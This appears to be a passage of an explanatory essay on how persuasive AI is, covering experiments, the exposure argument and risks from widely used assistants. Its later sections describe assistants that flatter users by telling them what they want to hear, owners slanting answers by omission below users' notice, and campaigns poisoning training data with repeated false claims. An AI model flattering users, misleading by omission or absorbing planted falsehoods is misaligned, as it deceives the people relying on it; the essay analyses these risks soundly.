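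*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for every case as the problem grows. It also proves that adopting a message is easy once someone supplies it. A lawyer may spend weeks looking for the argument that makes the facts fit together, and a jury can follow it in minutes. The proof also applies to machines, but a machine can search through many more possible arguments for the same money.

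Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion well before it surpassed people in general intelligence. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, but a 2025 revision dropped it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which 79 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion. These are forecasts and worries, and a company that predicts its products will be extraordinarily powerful is also advertising them.

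The experiments give this position mixed support. AI beat the debaters by writing more in the same time, and only matched them when the researchers slowed it down, so speed and stamina matter. Knowledge of the individual has mattered less than many people expected. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) argued that companies and campaigns could predict people's traits from their digital footprints and tailor appeals to them. But in the British study of 707 issues, personal information added only 0.4 points, perhaps because people reveal what a persuader needs to know once they start talking.

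A better test would last for months. Researchers could give volunteers an assistant to use every day and have it argue for a policy in some households, chosen at random. If half a year of contact changed people's minds no more than one good video does, human persuaders' lack of time and patience would no longer explain why they had so little effect.

### How many people listen

A persuader's total effect is the number of people reached multiplied by the average change per person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose a typical message reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 1 percent of them, or 100 people. A message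 three times as persuasive with the same reach would change 300 minds, while an ordinary message that reached a million people would change 10,000.

On this view, better models should do little for a campaign that cannot get people to talk to them. Getting two in every 113 viewers of an advertisement to start a conversation, instead of one, would help as much as doubling the chatbot's effect. According to The Spokesman-Review, the political scientist Ethan Porter thinks it will be very hard to persuade people even to engage with such chatbots outside experiments.

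Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, reach a similar conclusion for AI in general. They expect most people to keep reading little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. They see the largest effects in how AI helps groups with few resources produce propaganda and monitor people, and in how a state that controls the development of AI can build its own account of events into the technology. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, a Russian propaganda site published more articles on more topics with AI's help, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as before. Publishing more articles doesn't guarantee that more people will read them, though.

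Competition shrinks the effect further. If a defence lawyer in the courtroom example could order a test that always revealed the truth, the prosecutor's 60 convictions would fall to 30.

The exposure argument would be wrong if some messages were a hundred times as persuasive as others, or if a campaign that held few conversations substantially changed official vote counts. Neither has happened so far.

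### Assistants that people already consult

Reaching people is no longer the obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If slanted answers changed the votes of one in 200 of the 21 million or so Americans who have used AI for election information, about 105,000 votes would change, or 60 times the rough estimate for the texting vendor's conversations in the midterms. The one in 200 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the exposure argument gives more reason to worry about a widely used assistant than about a highly persuasive campaign chatbot.

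People's usual checks on a speaker may not protect them when the speaker is an AI assistant. An assistant that gets train times, recipes and tax forms right gives its user good evidence that it is competent. The user may then rely on it for questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether a senator's bill would raise rents. People who know that someone is selling something can allow for the seller's interest, but they can't learn the interests of an assistant's owner from its answers.

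An assistant could also mislead without making a false statement. *Believe Me*, a commentary on AI and news, points out that fact-checkers can debunk fabricated claims but have no false fact to catch in an article that leaves out relevant information. In the courtroom example, the judge at least knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, whereas someone who asks an assistant for the arguments on a ballot measure doesn't see which ones it left out.

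An assistant can be slanted without anyone intending it. Barnes expects that companies that train assistants on customers' approval will produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing views, which would be another cause of minimal effects. ChatGPT's slight lean towards users' own parties when it could remember past conversations is consistent with this. Outsiders can also try to influence an assistant. SEE Check reports that AI systems may treat a fabricated claim as fact if it is repeated often enough in their training data, and that state-backed campaigns could exploit this.

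The danger grows if one company or government controls many assistants. Burtell and Woodside warn that people's beliefs could come to depend heavily on the small group that runs the systems. Sensible users would try to protect themselves by asking several assistants. By the formula used earlier for repeated propaganda, five independent assistants that agreed would move an adult with settled views 21 percent of the way to their position. Five with the same owner should move that adult only 5 percent of the way, but users can't tell whether the assistants are independent. The owner would also have no one arguing the other side, much like a government with a monopoly on broadcasting, but its assistants could answer each listener's questions.

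Such an owner would still face some limits. People also learn from prices, neighbours and casualty lists, and those who caught an assistant lying could stop trusting it on everything else, or switch to a rival where the law allowed one. The owner would therefore have reason to keep any slant too small for a single user to notice. Outsiders could find it only by comparing answers across many accounts, as the Princeton researchers did before the midterms.
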